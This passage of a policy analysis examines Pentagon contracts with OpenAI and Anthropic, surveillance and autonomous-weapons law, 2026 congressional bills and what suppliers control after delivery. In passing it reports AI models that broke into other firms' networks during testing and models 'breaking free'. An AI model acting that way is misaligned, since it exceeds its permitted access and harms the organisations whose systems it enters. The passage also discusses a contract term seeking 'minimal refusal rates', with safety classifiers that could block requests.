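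Termination might also fail in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" comes from contract modification P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed documents, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, signed by both parties on February 6, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003, but does not establish that this was the version the Pentagon released.

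OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase is not in "any active" contract with OpenAI, which would be true even if the parties had signed a contract containing it on February 6 and replaced that contract on February 27. The government's lawyer withdrew the confirmation that the document was the signed version, then said days later that it was not the final text and that the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised to explain the mistake and then stopped answering The Intercept's questions. Neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI appears to have published the correct version by early December.

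OpenAI's account is plausible, since a department that wanted fewer refusals would naturally ask for them in a draft, and a records office could release the wrong file. But OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing one page of the signed contract, if the Pentagon used its power to allow that.

If OpenAI did agree to the phrase "minimal refusal", the damage to its position would depend on its other safeguards. Separate classifiers can still block requests that the model itself would accept, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean a model with few or no safeguards, as Khlaaf thinks it probably does. Anthropic also trained Claude Gov to refuse less. Still, such a term would mean that OpenAI had agreed to weaken one of its safeguards three weeks before it criticized other labs for doing so.

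The redacted "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment might show who controls the safeguards. It could give OpenAI the right to run its classifiers and inspect their logs, or it could equally describe how the Pentagon supervises the system or can overrule a refusal. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's red lines are "reflected in our signed agreement." The published clauses reflect them only with the exceptions described above, so either the unpublished parts contain firmer bans or Evans overstated how closely the agreement matches the red lines.

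### Intelligence agencies and the promised working group

OpenAI also announced on March 2 the Pentagon's affirmation that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services under the agreement. This may be a stronger limit than any of the surveillance clauses, because it excludes whole organizations regardless of what an analyst intends. OpenAI described the exclusion but did not publish its wording.

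The exclusion applies to agencies but doesn't rule out intelligence work by other parts of the Pentagon. The contract has a paragraph on "intelligence activities," and combatant commands have their own intelligence staffs. Laperruque asks whether NSA employees on a joint task force could use the system, and whether the NSA could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a query for it. US Cyber Command works closely with the NSA but is a military command, so it presumably falls outside the exclusion. According to HigherGov, it had already made a $3.5 million agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on its AI platform.

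The parties can also end the exclusion at any time. OpenAI wrote that serving these agencies would need "a new agreement," while Altman, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), called it "a follow-on modification," which sounds easier. OpenAI has wanted this business for some time. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mulligan said in June 2025 she was working on a project with the intelligence community, and the company's July 2026 principles do not exclude intelligence operations.

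OpenAI does not appear to have announced terms with the NSA or another Pentagon intelligence agency by early December 2026, though such an agreement could be secret. It has expanded its other defense work. The Pentagon announced in August that ChatGPT had joined GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In November, NATO staff built and deployed AI agents in an exercise with OpenAI's help (Tucker, 2026, *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*). The protections OpenAI described in February are part of its agreement for classified networks, so they cover these other customers only if their own agreements include them.

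The Pentagon also planned a working group of leaders from AI labs, cloud providers and its own policy and operations staff. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum on privacy and new AI capabilities. There is no public record of a meeting, although the group may have met in private. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures in August, but that was a separate effort. The working group would be a sensible place to agree on whether a single search of purchased data counts as "monitoring," which OpenAI needs to know before it can decide what its classifiers should block.

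## The case for legislation, and the case for refusing the work

Some critics doubt that a company's terms can be the main safeguard, whether Anthropic or OpenAI wrote them. One group thinks Congress should decide questions such as whether one search of purchased data counts as "monitoring." If OpenAI and the Pentagon privately agree on the answer, they will have settled a question about Americans' privacy that no legislator voted on. Another group thinks developers should not sell models to armed forces at all, or at least not for targeting and surveillance.

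### What a contract cannot do for the public

Suppose an analyst runs Brad Carson's search, and the model returns the name of a woman in Tulsa who went to the mosque and booked a trip to New York. If the search broke OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI could complain, but the woman could not because she is not a party to it. She also could not check whether the search broke the agreement, since much of the text is secret. If the analyst had used another supplier's model, the agreement would not apply at all. OpenAI and the Pentagon added their language on purchased data within days of signing, and they could remove it as quickly.

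Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, calls this "regulation by contract." In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, a comment published by Oxford University in March 2026, Rosen argues that companies wrote limits into their usage policies because the government had no clear framework. She points out that OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hurriedly, in private and without congressional oversight. She also thinks law and policy have neglected AI that helps choose targets but doesn't fire at them, which armies have already used in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran.

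Congress may know little more than the public. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts from legislators, such as which types of AI systems it is adopting and how safe they are. Many of the systems are proprietary, so the Pentagon itself may lack the data to monitor them.

A statute would bind intelligence analysts whichever AI model they used, and it would last until Congress changed it. But it would not automatically help the people they search for, who would still have to show a court that the search happened. Congress would have to give those people a workable right to sue, or have someone else check that analysts comply.

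Germany has done some of this for its foreign intelligence service, the BND. In May 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled, in a case brought by Reporters Without Borders and several journalists, that the constitution protects foreigners abroad from the service's surveillance. The court heard the case although the journalists could not prove that the BND had intercepted their communications. Parliament then rewrote the law, and since 2022 a council that includes former senior federal judges has had to approve many surveillance measures in advance. The law binds the BND whatever software it uses, though it is not about AI. It also protects foreign nationals, while Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's agreement nor OpenAI's prohibits mass surveillance of them.

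Germany is unusual, though. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

### The bills of 2026

Senate Democrats began drafting limits while the Pentagon was still in a dispute with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). By July, members of Congress had introduced at least six bills. The bills' best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill.

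| Bill | Introduced | Main rules | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | March | Bars AI from launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance at home, and lethal autonomous strikes without human authorization | Slotkin expected it to enter the Senate defense bill |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | June 2 | Bars most autonomous weapons, most AI analysis of individual Americans, and AI selection of nuclear targets | Sent to committee; no co-sponsors at launch |
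| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act (Kelly) | June 4 | Requires human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons | Sent to committee; large parts are in the Senate defense bill |
| HALO Act (Schiff) | June | Covers weapons that can identify, select or engage targets without an operator | No sign of a separate vote |
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | June 8 | Requires reviews and testing; restricts nuclear launch, domestic tracking and lethal force | Main basis of the Senate defense bill |
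| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (Beyer, House) | July | Requires "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" | No sign of a separate vote |
| Senate defense bill, S. 4784 | June 15 | Writes human oversight and weapons reviews into law | Passed committee |
| House defense bill, H.R. 8800 | May 13 | Committee version tells the Pentagon to update its own policy | Passed the House in July |

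Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, comes closest to the fixed prohibitions Anthropic wanted and is much better defined. It would bar the Pentagon from using AI to query information about a "United States person" in the country in order to track that person, map their associations or movements, assign a threat score, or compile a dossier. That would stop the Tulsa search in most cases. An exception lets analysts look for a "specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the department's personnel, facilities or operations. But an analyst who starts with everyone at a mosque has not yet identified a specific threat.

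The bill also settles some cases that Anthropic's wording left open. Emil Michael's laser could defend a base on its own if an operator could stop it and the department had first certified that it had passed legal review and testing. It could even fire on a crewed aircraft, because the bill counts military aircraft as equipment, not people. A drone released to find and destroy any armored vehicle in a ten-kilometer square would probably be illegal, since it would choose its own targets and would not be defending anything nearby.

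Legislators can write bad clauses too. One provision says the Pentagon may not use AI "solely on the basis of activity protected by the First Amendment," but it seems to be missing the words that specify which use is prohibited.

Gillibrand planned to offer parts of the bill as amendments to the defense bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the text of her own bill to go into the defense bill before debate began, which she took as a sign of agreement between the parties.

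The Senate Armed Services Committee mostly chose a different model. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI under rigorous human oversight.

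The Coons and Reed bill would bar the use of AI to monitor, track or profile people believed to be in the United States without a warrant, "regardless of the origin of the data used." The ban therefore covers purchased records and protects noncitizens in the country as well as citizens. But the bill makes an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law." If buying and searching the records is legal today, the Pentagon can argue that it would remain legal under the bill. A court might resist a reading that left the ban with no effect, just as it might with OpenAI's contract. Still, it is odd for Congress, which can change the law, to write the same kind of clause that critics attacked in that contract. Liang finds the committee's version less specific on domestic surveillance than the other senators' bills.

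The weapons rules have a similar weakness. The Coons and Reed bill forbids lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment," a phrase borrowed from the Pentagon's directive on such weapons. It defines two levels by how dangerous the weapon would be if it failed, but does not say what a person must do at either level. The bill could allow the drone in the ten-kilometer square, because it accepts weapons designed to finish their attacks within a set time and area. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, reviews each weapon before prototyping and again before use.

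The committee's text adds substantive safeguards. According to Liang, it requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon and end an attack, that the system record how it selected targets, and that the Pentagon track failures and near misses. Because these would be statutory duties, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. But the testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the safeguards would not protect anyone without staff to do the checks.

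The House left more to the Pentagon. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), describes a committee version of the bill that gives the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for naming the people who authorize, supervise and stop an attack. President Trump had ordered the directive rewritten within 90 days, so the Pentagon could finish its own rewrite long before the House deadline.

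The House passed its defense bill 216 to 212, Williams (2026) reported in July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. By mid-October the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later the Center for American Progress was urging Congress to put "robust guardrails" into the final act. The two chambers do not appear to have agreed on a text by early December, so none of these rules is binding yet.

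### Whether legislation comes too late

People who defend company terms reply that the models are already in use and that a contract is the only new limit anyone can get while Congress deliberates. Last year's defense act supports their argument. It told the Pentagon to build a standard way of assessing its AI models, but the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the first assessments of major systems can wait until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues observe that developers release new frontier models many times a year. The act also covers only systems with at least 500 users, so it could miss a powerful model that a small targeting cell relies on. Reform was also slow in Germany, where the journalists complained in 2017 and the new council started work in 2022.

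Congress can pass outright bans when it wants to, however. Basumallik and colleagues note that the 2019 act effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and that last year's act banned DeepSeek's AI. Neither ban depended on a Pentagon directive. The committee text on autonomous weapons also appeared less than four months after Anthropic's talks collapsed, which is fast for Congress. The bills are slow mostly because the parties and the two chambers disagree about how much to restrict the Pentagon, not because the subject is technical.

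Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed rule could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it before it became obsolete. That would address the concern about locking in rules for a technology that changes every few months, but it would also give the Pentagon a regular chance to seek a weaker rule.

Contracts can do more than provide temporary protection, because legislation can also work through them. Gillibrand's bill would require every agreement for a frontier model to include a clause obliging the developer to report stolen model weights within 72 hours and newly discovered dangerous behavior within seven days. The Pentagon would then have to notify Congress. The clause would bind every supplier to the same terms, which the separate negotiations of 2026 did not do.

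### Refusing to sell

Legislation would set rules for what the military may do with a model, but developers would still have to decide whether to supply one. Some employees and campaigners think they should refuse because the contracts are weak. A developer that cannot see how a classified customer uses its model, or stop a use it discovers, can control only whether to sell it.

Toh and Ayoub most want to prevent mistaken killings. They report that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence informed Israeli strikes in Gaza that killed scores of civilians, and they warn that officers who are supposed to check a machine's targets may come to defer to it. But they call for stronger checks rather than a boycott.

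Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also does not demand that developers refuse the work, but her criticism undermines the usual argument for selling to the Pentagon, that a responsible developer inside it can make its AI safer. She questions whether companies whose models broke into other firms' networks during testing are fit to help design military safeguards. She calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" for AI labs to decide which risks are acceptable when lives are at stake, and she wants independent assessments.

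Campaigners against autonomous weapons have called both for laws and for refusing the work. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a pledge in which signatories called for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and promised not to take part in making, trading or using them. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals signed at the start, including Google's lab DeepMind and Elon Musk. Google and Musk's xAI have since agreed to put their models on classified networks. The wording on weapons in Google's reported contract is much softer than the pledge DeepMind signed, though neither company's agreement proves that the pledge has been broken.

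### What employees asked for, and what they got

The protests since 2024 have been smaller than the one over Project Maven, or at least less successful. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end military access to its technology and set up a body to prevent such use in future. TIME revealed the letter that August and reported that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, had told a staff meeting that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Signatories said they had received no meaningful response. About eight months after Ibrahim's assurance, Google deleted the public promise it was based on.

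Google had been harsher with employees who occupied its offices in April 2024 in protest of a cloud contract with the Israeli government, firing 28 at first and more within days. A year later, the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were trying to unionize, partly because of the deleted promise.

In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," asking their employers to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The employees could coordinate across companies on these limits, which OpenAI thought antitrust law barred the companies themselves from discussing. The letter allowed for other military work, so it was closer to Anthropic's position than to a refusal to sell. OpenAI signed its agreement anyway, then added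 the language on purchased data after further protest. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March, saying that surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

Employees have won changes in wording, and in 2018 they won a larger concession, but since 2024 they have not made any large developer give up a defense contract. Anthropic lost its contract because its chief executive refused the Pentagon's terms.

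### Who does the work instead

The standard reply to refusal is that somebody less careful will take the contract. There is good evidence that somebody will take it. After Google left Project Maven, the program grew into a permanent part of the defense budget. Toh and Ayoub report that the military has used Maven's tools to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine, and that planned spending on the Maven Smart System has risen to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The Pentagon's contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms also went ahead after Google withdrew. One of the successful teams, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines.

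It is much harder to show that the replacements were less careful. The Maven Smart System ended up running Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic now has stricter public rules on weapons than Google does. OpenAI also has red lines, however weakly its contract reflects them. The argument against refusing needs evidence that strikes go wrong less often with a cautious supplier's model than with another's, and no public evidence compares the two. Every supplier can also make this argument about every other, and if they all do, nobody refuses and the Pentagon gets the terms it wants from all of them.

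Refusal also has more effect when the supplier is hard to replace. After the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and in October observers still could not tell whether it had found an adequate substitute. A delay that long might matter to someone who hopes Congress will act in the meantime. Refusal would have less effect now that eight companies have agreements for classified networks, and almost none for a model whose weights anyone can download.

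Many people who dislike military sales would accept a partial refusal, in which a developer supplies software for logistics and cyber defense but not for targeting or surveillance. This keeps the useful work and avoids the most harmful uses. But it also creates the problems that a complete refusal avoids, because the developer has to define targeting, persuade the Pentagon to agree to the definition in writing, and find out whether an analyst has started using a logistics tool to look up people in the United States.

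## What a lawful-use clause permits in surveillance and autonomous weapons

An "any lawful use" clause guards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only as far as the law does. Domestic surveillance laws mostly regulate how an agency intercepts or demands information. They place far fewer limits on what it does with records it buys, and no federal statute specifically limits autonomous weapons. OpenAI has argued that the law goes far enough. In an FAQ that *All Lawful Use* quotes, the company was confident that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, partly because of "existing laws that heavily restrict DoW from domestic surveillance."

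A supplier would also struggle to prove a breach. inrearkansas argues that a use does not break such a clause if it is only arguably illegal, and that few national security practices are clearly illegal because so few reach a court. The first claim slightly overstates contract law, since a court could later hold the use unlawful. Until a court does so, the supplier has only its own lawyers' opinion to set against the government's.

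### What the law says about Americans' data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to look where a person reasonably expects privacy. For decades courts held that people give up that expectation in records they hand to a company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for long-term location records held by phone carriers.

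The Court widened the exception on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had used a geofence warrant, which demands data on every phone near a crime, to get two hours of location records from Google. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) explains that the Court ruled this a search even though the period was short and Google held the data. The Court voted 6 to 3, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment*, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

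Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government must generally show a special court probable cause to believe that each target of a wiretap or similar intelligence surveillance is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 of the act removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that agencies used Section 702 to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year. When one of those foreigners exchanged messages with an American, the agency got the American's messages too, which lawyers call incidental collection.

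Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had already approved it through March 2027, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that after that approval ends, the government will generally need a separate order for each target unless Congress revives the program. It also describes a letter in which two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. The meaning of "lawful" could therefore become stricter in 2027 because of the lapse, or looser because of an executive order.

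Once an agency holds the messages, it can search them for an American's name. For years, agencies other than the FBI needed little more than an intelligence reason to run such a search. In a decision published in January 2025, a federal judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching Section 702 data for a US resident's communications, but that ruling does not bind other courts.

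Executive Order 12333 governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not cover. It lets agencies collect and keep information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General approves. The Pentagon's procedures, set out in a 2016 manual, require its intelligence units to have an authorized mission and a reasonable belief that they need the information. The units can generally hold incidentally collected data about people in the United States for up to five years while they decide whether to keep it. They should tailor their searches to avoid irrelevant information about Americans, and they may not collect information about Americans solely to monitor activity the First Amendment protects.

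These are meaningful restrictions, but the Pentagon mostly enforces them itself. inrearkansas notes that judges do not review the procedures, and suggests that a shrewd official would have Army intelligence, rather than the National Security Agency, run a powerful AI system, because a court oversees the NSA's FISA work.

### Data the government buys

Under the manual, information is publicly available if any member of the public could buy it. This definition matters because the 1986 law on stored communications, which generally stops phone and email companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, does not cover most data brokers. An app can sell a user's location data to a broker, and the broker can sell it to the Army.

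The Pentagon has said it thinks buying Americans' data without a warrant is legal. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. In letters Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought records of Americans' internet traffic, and the Pentagon's intelligence chief wrote that he knew of no law or ruling that required a court order. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for such purchases and that no independent court has ruled on them.

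*Chatrie* makes the Pentagon's position on location data harder to defend. The Court found that a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy in his cell-phone location information," as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss. If that expectation belongs to the person carrying the phone, it is hard to see why the government could end it by buying the records. The government can answer that Google was responding to a legal demand, while a broker sells willingly to anyone. A court could accept either argument. The Pentagon's position is stronger for browsing records, because the Supreme Court has not extended similar protection to them.

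*All Lawful Use* overstates agencies' freedom when it says they can do whatever they want with most purchased data, because the Pentagon's manual still applies to its intelligence units. But the department itself set most of the limits on analyzing a purchased database, and whether the Constitution adds any is unsettled.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The law of war applies to an autonomous weapon as it does to a rifle. Whoever uses the weapon must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The main rule written for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023).

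The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With either kind, the people in charge must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate," and *All Lawful Use* quotes the government's explanation that it "is a flexible term" whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment over the use of force does not have to mean approving each shot, and a commander who decides when and where to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment.

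An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. Emil Michael is one of the three who approve development. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against incoming missiles and drones, so Michael's anti-drone laser would probably be exempt. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review.

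The directive also requires realistic testing, and a significant software change can require retesting the system. This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. A weapon must also be able to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban any type of weapon. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that the revision grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles and a flowchart, but did not forbid "killer robots." CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that the previous version did not require a human in the loop and exempted cyber weapons. It also called the senior review "incredibly rigorous."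 Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but considered the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) is more reassuring. It interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorize any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and it found no reports of one in use. But the Pentagon has not said this directly, and three officials could approve the first such weapon at any time.

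The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without congressional approval, though it must report changes to Congress. A deputy secretary signed the 2023 version, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive the directive's requirements.

President Trump ordered a new version on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, and called for annual reviews after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn against a rapid update that would compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). On July 24, Just Security described the update as still pending. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

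### A million location profiles

Suppose an Army intelligence unit buys a year of phone location data for a city of a million people. It asks a model to work out where each person sleeps, works and worships, and to flag anyone who may be meeting foreign spies.

An "any lawful use" clause probably permits this if the Pentagon's lawyers approve. Looking for foreign spies is an authorized mission, and the manual allows the purchase. A cautious lawyer might object that a search covering everybody is hardly tailored, or that *Chatrie* protects the data. The supplier could make the same objections but would have no separate promise to rely on.

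OpenAI's February ban on "unconstrained monitoring" adds little, since the unit could cite the manual as a constraint. The March addition, which bans "deliberate" tracking of Americans through purchased data, is much more useful. The unit would presumably reply that it was looking for spies and studied everyone else incidentally. That reply is weaker here than for a bulk purchase that happens to include some Americans, because the unit has told the model to write a file on every resident. OpenAI's contract is better read as forbidding the project, although the words "consistent with applicable laws" give the Pentagon another argument.

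The March addition would still leave some residents unprotected. inrearkansas suspects that the odd phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" is there so that the Pentagon can monitor undocumented immigrants. The Army might therefore try to keep only the profiles of people outside those categories. But a model may have to examine everyone's movements to work out who those people are.

A fixed prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans gives a clearer answer. The Tulsa search was a hard case because the model examined many people but named only a few. Here the model examines and reports on a million people, so the project is "mass" by either count. The Pentagon could still insist that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance. A clause that bans building profiles from purchased data would remove that argument.

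### A drone swarm with standing orders

In the second case, a brigade commander signs an order, valid for 48 hours, that allows a swarm of 40 drones to attack enemy armored vehicles anywhere in a ten-kilometer square. A model picks the vehicles and assigns the drones. The commander can recall the swarm, but nobody approves individual targets.

The swarm is probably autonomous under the directive, because the commander chooses only a type of target and leaves the model to select individual targets. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's examples of a "specific target group" include a particular formation of enemy tanks, and suggests that "any armored vehicle" is too broad. The swarm would need senior review because it is an offensive weapon. Once it had passed the review and its tests, or received a waiver, an "any lawful use" clause would permit the supplier's model to direct it within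 the law of war.

The classification could change during a mission. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched against a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. The swarm looks semi-autonomous at launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one at a time. If the swarm does, its software may be choosing targets that no person selected.

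OpenAI's published clause would probably not stop the swarm, because it applies only where a rule "requires human control," and the directive requires human judgment. OpenAI could argue that the two phrases mean the same thing. Even then, the Pentagon would say the model was not directing the weapons "independently," since a commander had set the area, the time and the type of target.

Neither of Anthropic's definitions would clearly prohibit an attack when a commander authorizes it and can end it but never sees the targets. The Pentagon could say that the commander is both in the loop and overseeing the attack. Anthropic might answer that a person who never sees the targets is not overseeing their selection. A prohibition would settle the question only if it required a person to approve each target or each particular group of targets.

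| Contract wording | A million location profiles | A swarm with standing orders |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Probably permitted with internal approval. **Disputed:** whether the Fourth Amendment covers purchased location data | Permitted after senior review and testing, or a waiver. **Disputed:** how much human judgment is "appropriate" |
| OpenAI's published clauses | Probably barred for Americans by the March addition. **Disputed:** "deliberate," and the effect of "consistent with applicable laws" | Probably permitted after approval. **Disputed:** whether human judgment means human control, and what "independently" excludes |
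| Fixed prohibition | Barred for Americans. **Disputed:** whether analyzing purchased data is "surveillance," unless the clause settles it | Unclear in Anthropic's wording. **Disputed:** whether a standing order puts a person in the loop. Barred if a person must approve each target |

### Whether scale changes the answer

People who trust existing law can fairly say that the first case is subject to more checks than the phrase "any lawful use" suggests. The unit needs a mission and approval, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits police work by soldiers. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally stops agencies from keeping records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, and a list of who attends which mosque appears to be such a record. The Act has exceptions, including one for authorized law enforcement. The June memorandum also bars using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance"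 and holds commanders accountable. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service, and the ban does not cover surveillance that is authorized and lawful. Still, an officer who ignored all these rules would risk their career.

Some evidence suggests that internal rules work. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden in 2021 that its staff needed special permission to search location data from American phones, and that they had received it only five times in two and a half years.

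But that record comes from a time when a person had to think of each search and read the results. If an analyst took an hour to study one resident's movements, a million profiles would take 500 analysts a full year. No agency would have spent that much on the residents of one city, so nobody needed a rule against it. With a capable model, the unit could ask for permission once and get a million profiles. *All Lawful Use* gives the example of a "presumed loyalty" score for every citizen, based on a meaningful reading of all the messages in a database instead of a keyword search.

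Justice Samuel Alito noted the same change in a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a suspect's car, writing that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both suggest that the Court is willing to replace some of that practical protection with legal protection, but it moves slowly, and the two decisions came eight years apart. Surveillance can continue for years before the law restricts it. Laperruque recalls that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for about a decade under a section of FISA.

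The argument from scale is weaker for weapons. Each attack by the swarm must satisfy the law of war, so using a model that cannot tell a tank from a school bus is unlawful even once. No comparable rule limits the number of profiles an agency may build. Scale can still weaken the directive's standard, however. An officer who approves a single missile strike and one whose order covers 40 drones for two days may both have exercised "appropriate" judgment, but the second has left far more of the decisions to software. Requiring approval of every target would not fully solve this. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose human reviewers spent less than a minute on each target and described themselves as a rubber stamp.

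### What would settle it

To settle the constitutional question, a court would have to rule on whether the government searches a person when it buys location data about them. *Chatrie* is unlikely to produce that ruling when it returns to the lower court, because the remaining dispute is about the warrant. A prosecution that relied on purchased data would be a better opportunity, since the defendant would know about the purchase and have a clear reason to challenge it. Intelligence units can avoid such a challenge by keeping the data they buy out of criminal trials.

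Congress could act sooner by requiring every agency to get a court order before buying data it would need a warrant to demand. A narrower law might not cover the Army. For example, Bill Sponsor's outline of S. 4082 lists a ban on federal law enforcement buying personal data from brokers. The Pentagon and the Attorney General could also restrict purchases by changing the manual's definition of publicly available information, though a later administration could change it back.

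For weapons, the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 could resolve much of the uncertainty by specifying whether a person must select each target or may authorize a class of targets, and what a swarm must do when its target group scatters. Suppliers would then know what they are agreeing to when they accept "any lawful use." But this would protect them only until the next revision, and the president has asked the Pentagon to consider revising the directive every year. A supplier that wanted a lasting limit on swarms would need a statute or its own fixed prohibition.

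## Whether a supplier's limits endanger military operations, and how the courts have ruled

The Pentagon argues that a supplier that writes its own prohibitions into a contract is a danger, because in a crisis it might withhold a model, alter it or shut it off because it disapproved of how soldiers were using it. Anthropic says it never would and could not. Two federal courts have ruled on the dispute since March 2026, with opposite results.

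Emil Michael made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated March 2, 2026, the only analysis behind Hegseth's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the memo in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Michael wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party."

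### What a supplier controls after delivery

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, swore in a declaration that the company cannot log in to Claude, change it or shut it down after delivering it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The model does not change on its own, either. Anthropic therefore could not alter or disable the model even if it learned that officers were using it on a classified network to plan a strike that broke its terms. It would probably never learn of the strike, because it can't read the officers' prompts.

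Anthropic also cannot push an update to a running model. A new version of Claude is a separate model that replaces the old one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test it first, partly with prompts that imitate the intended work, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to deploy it.

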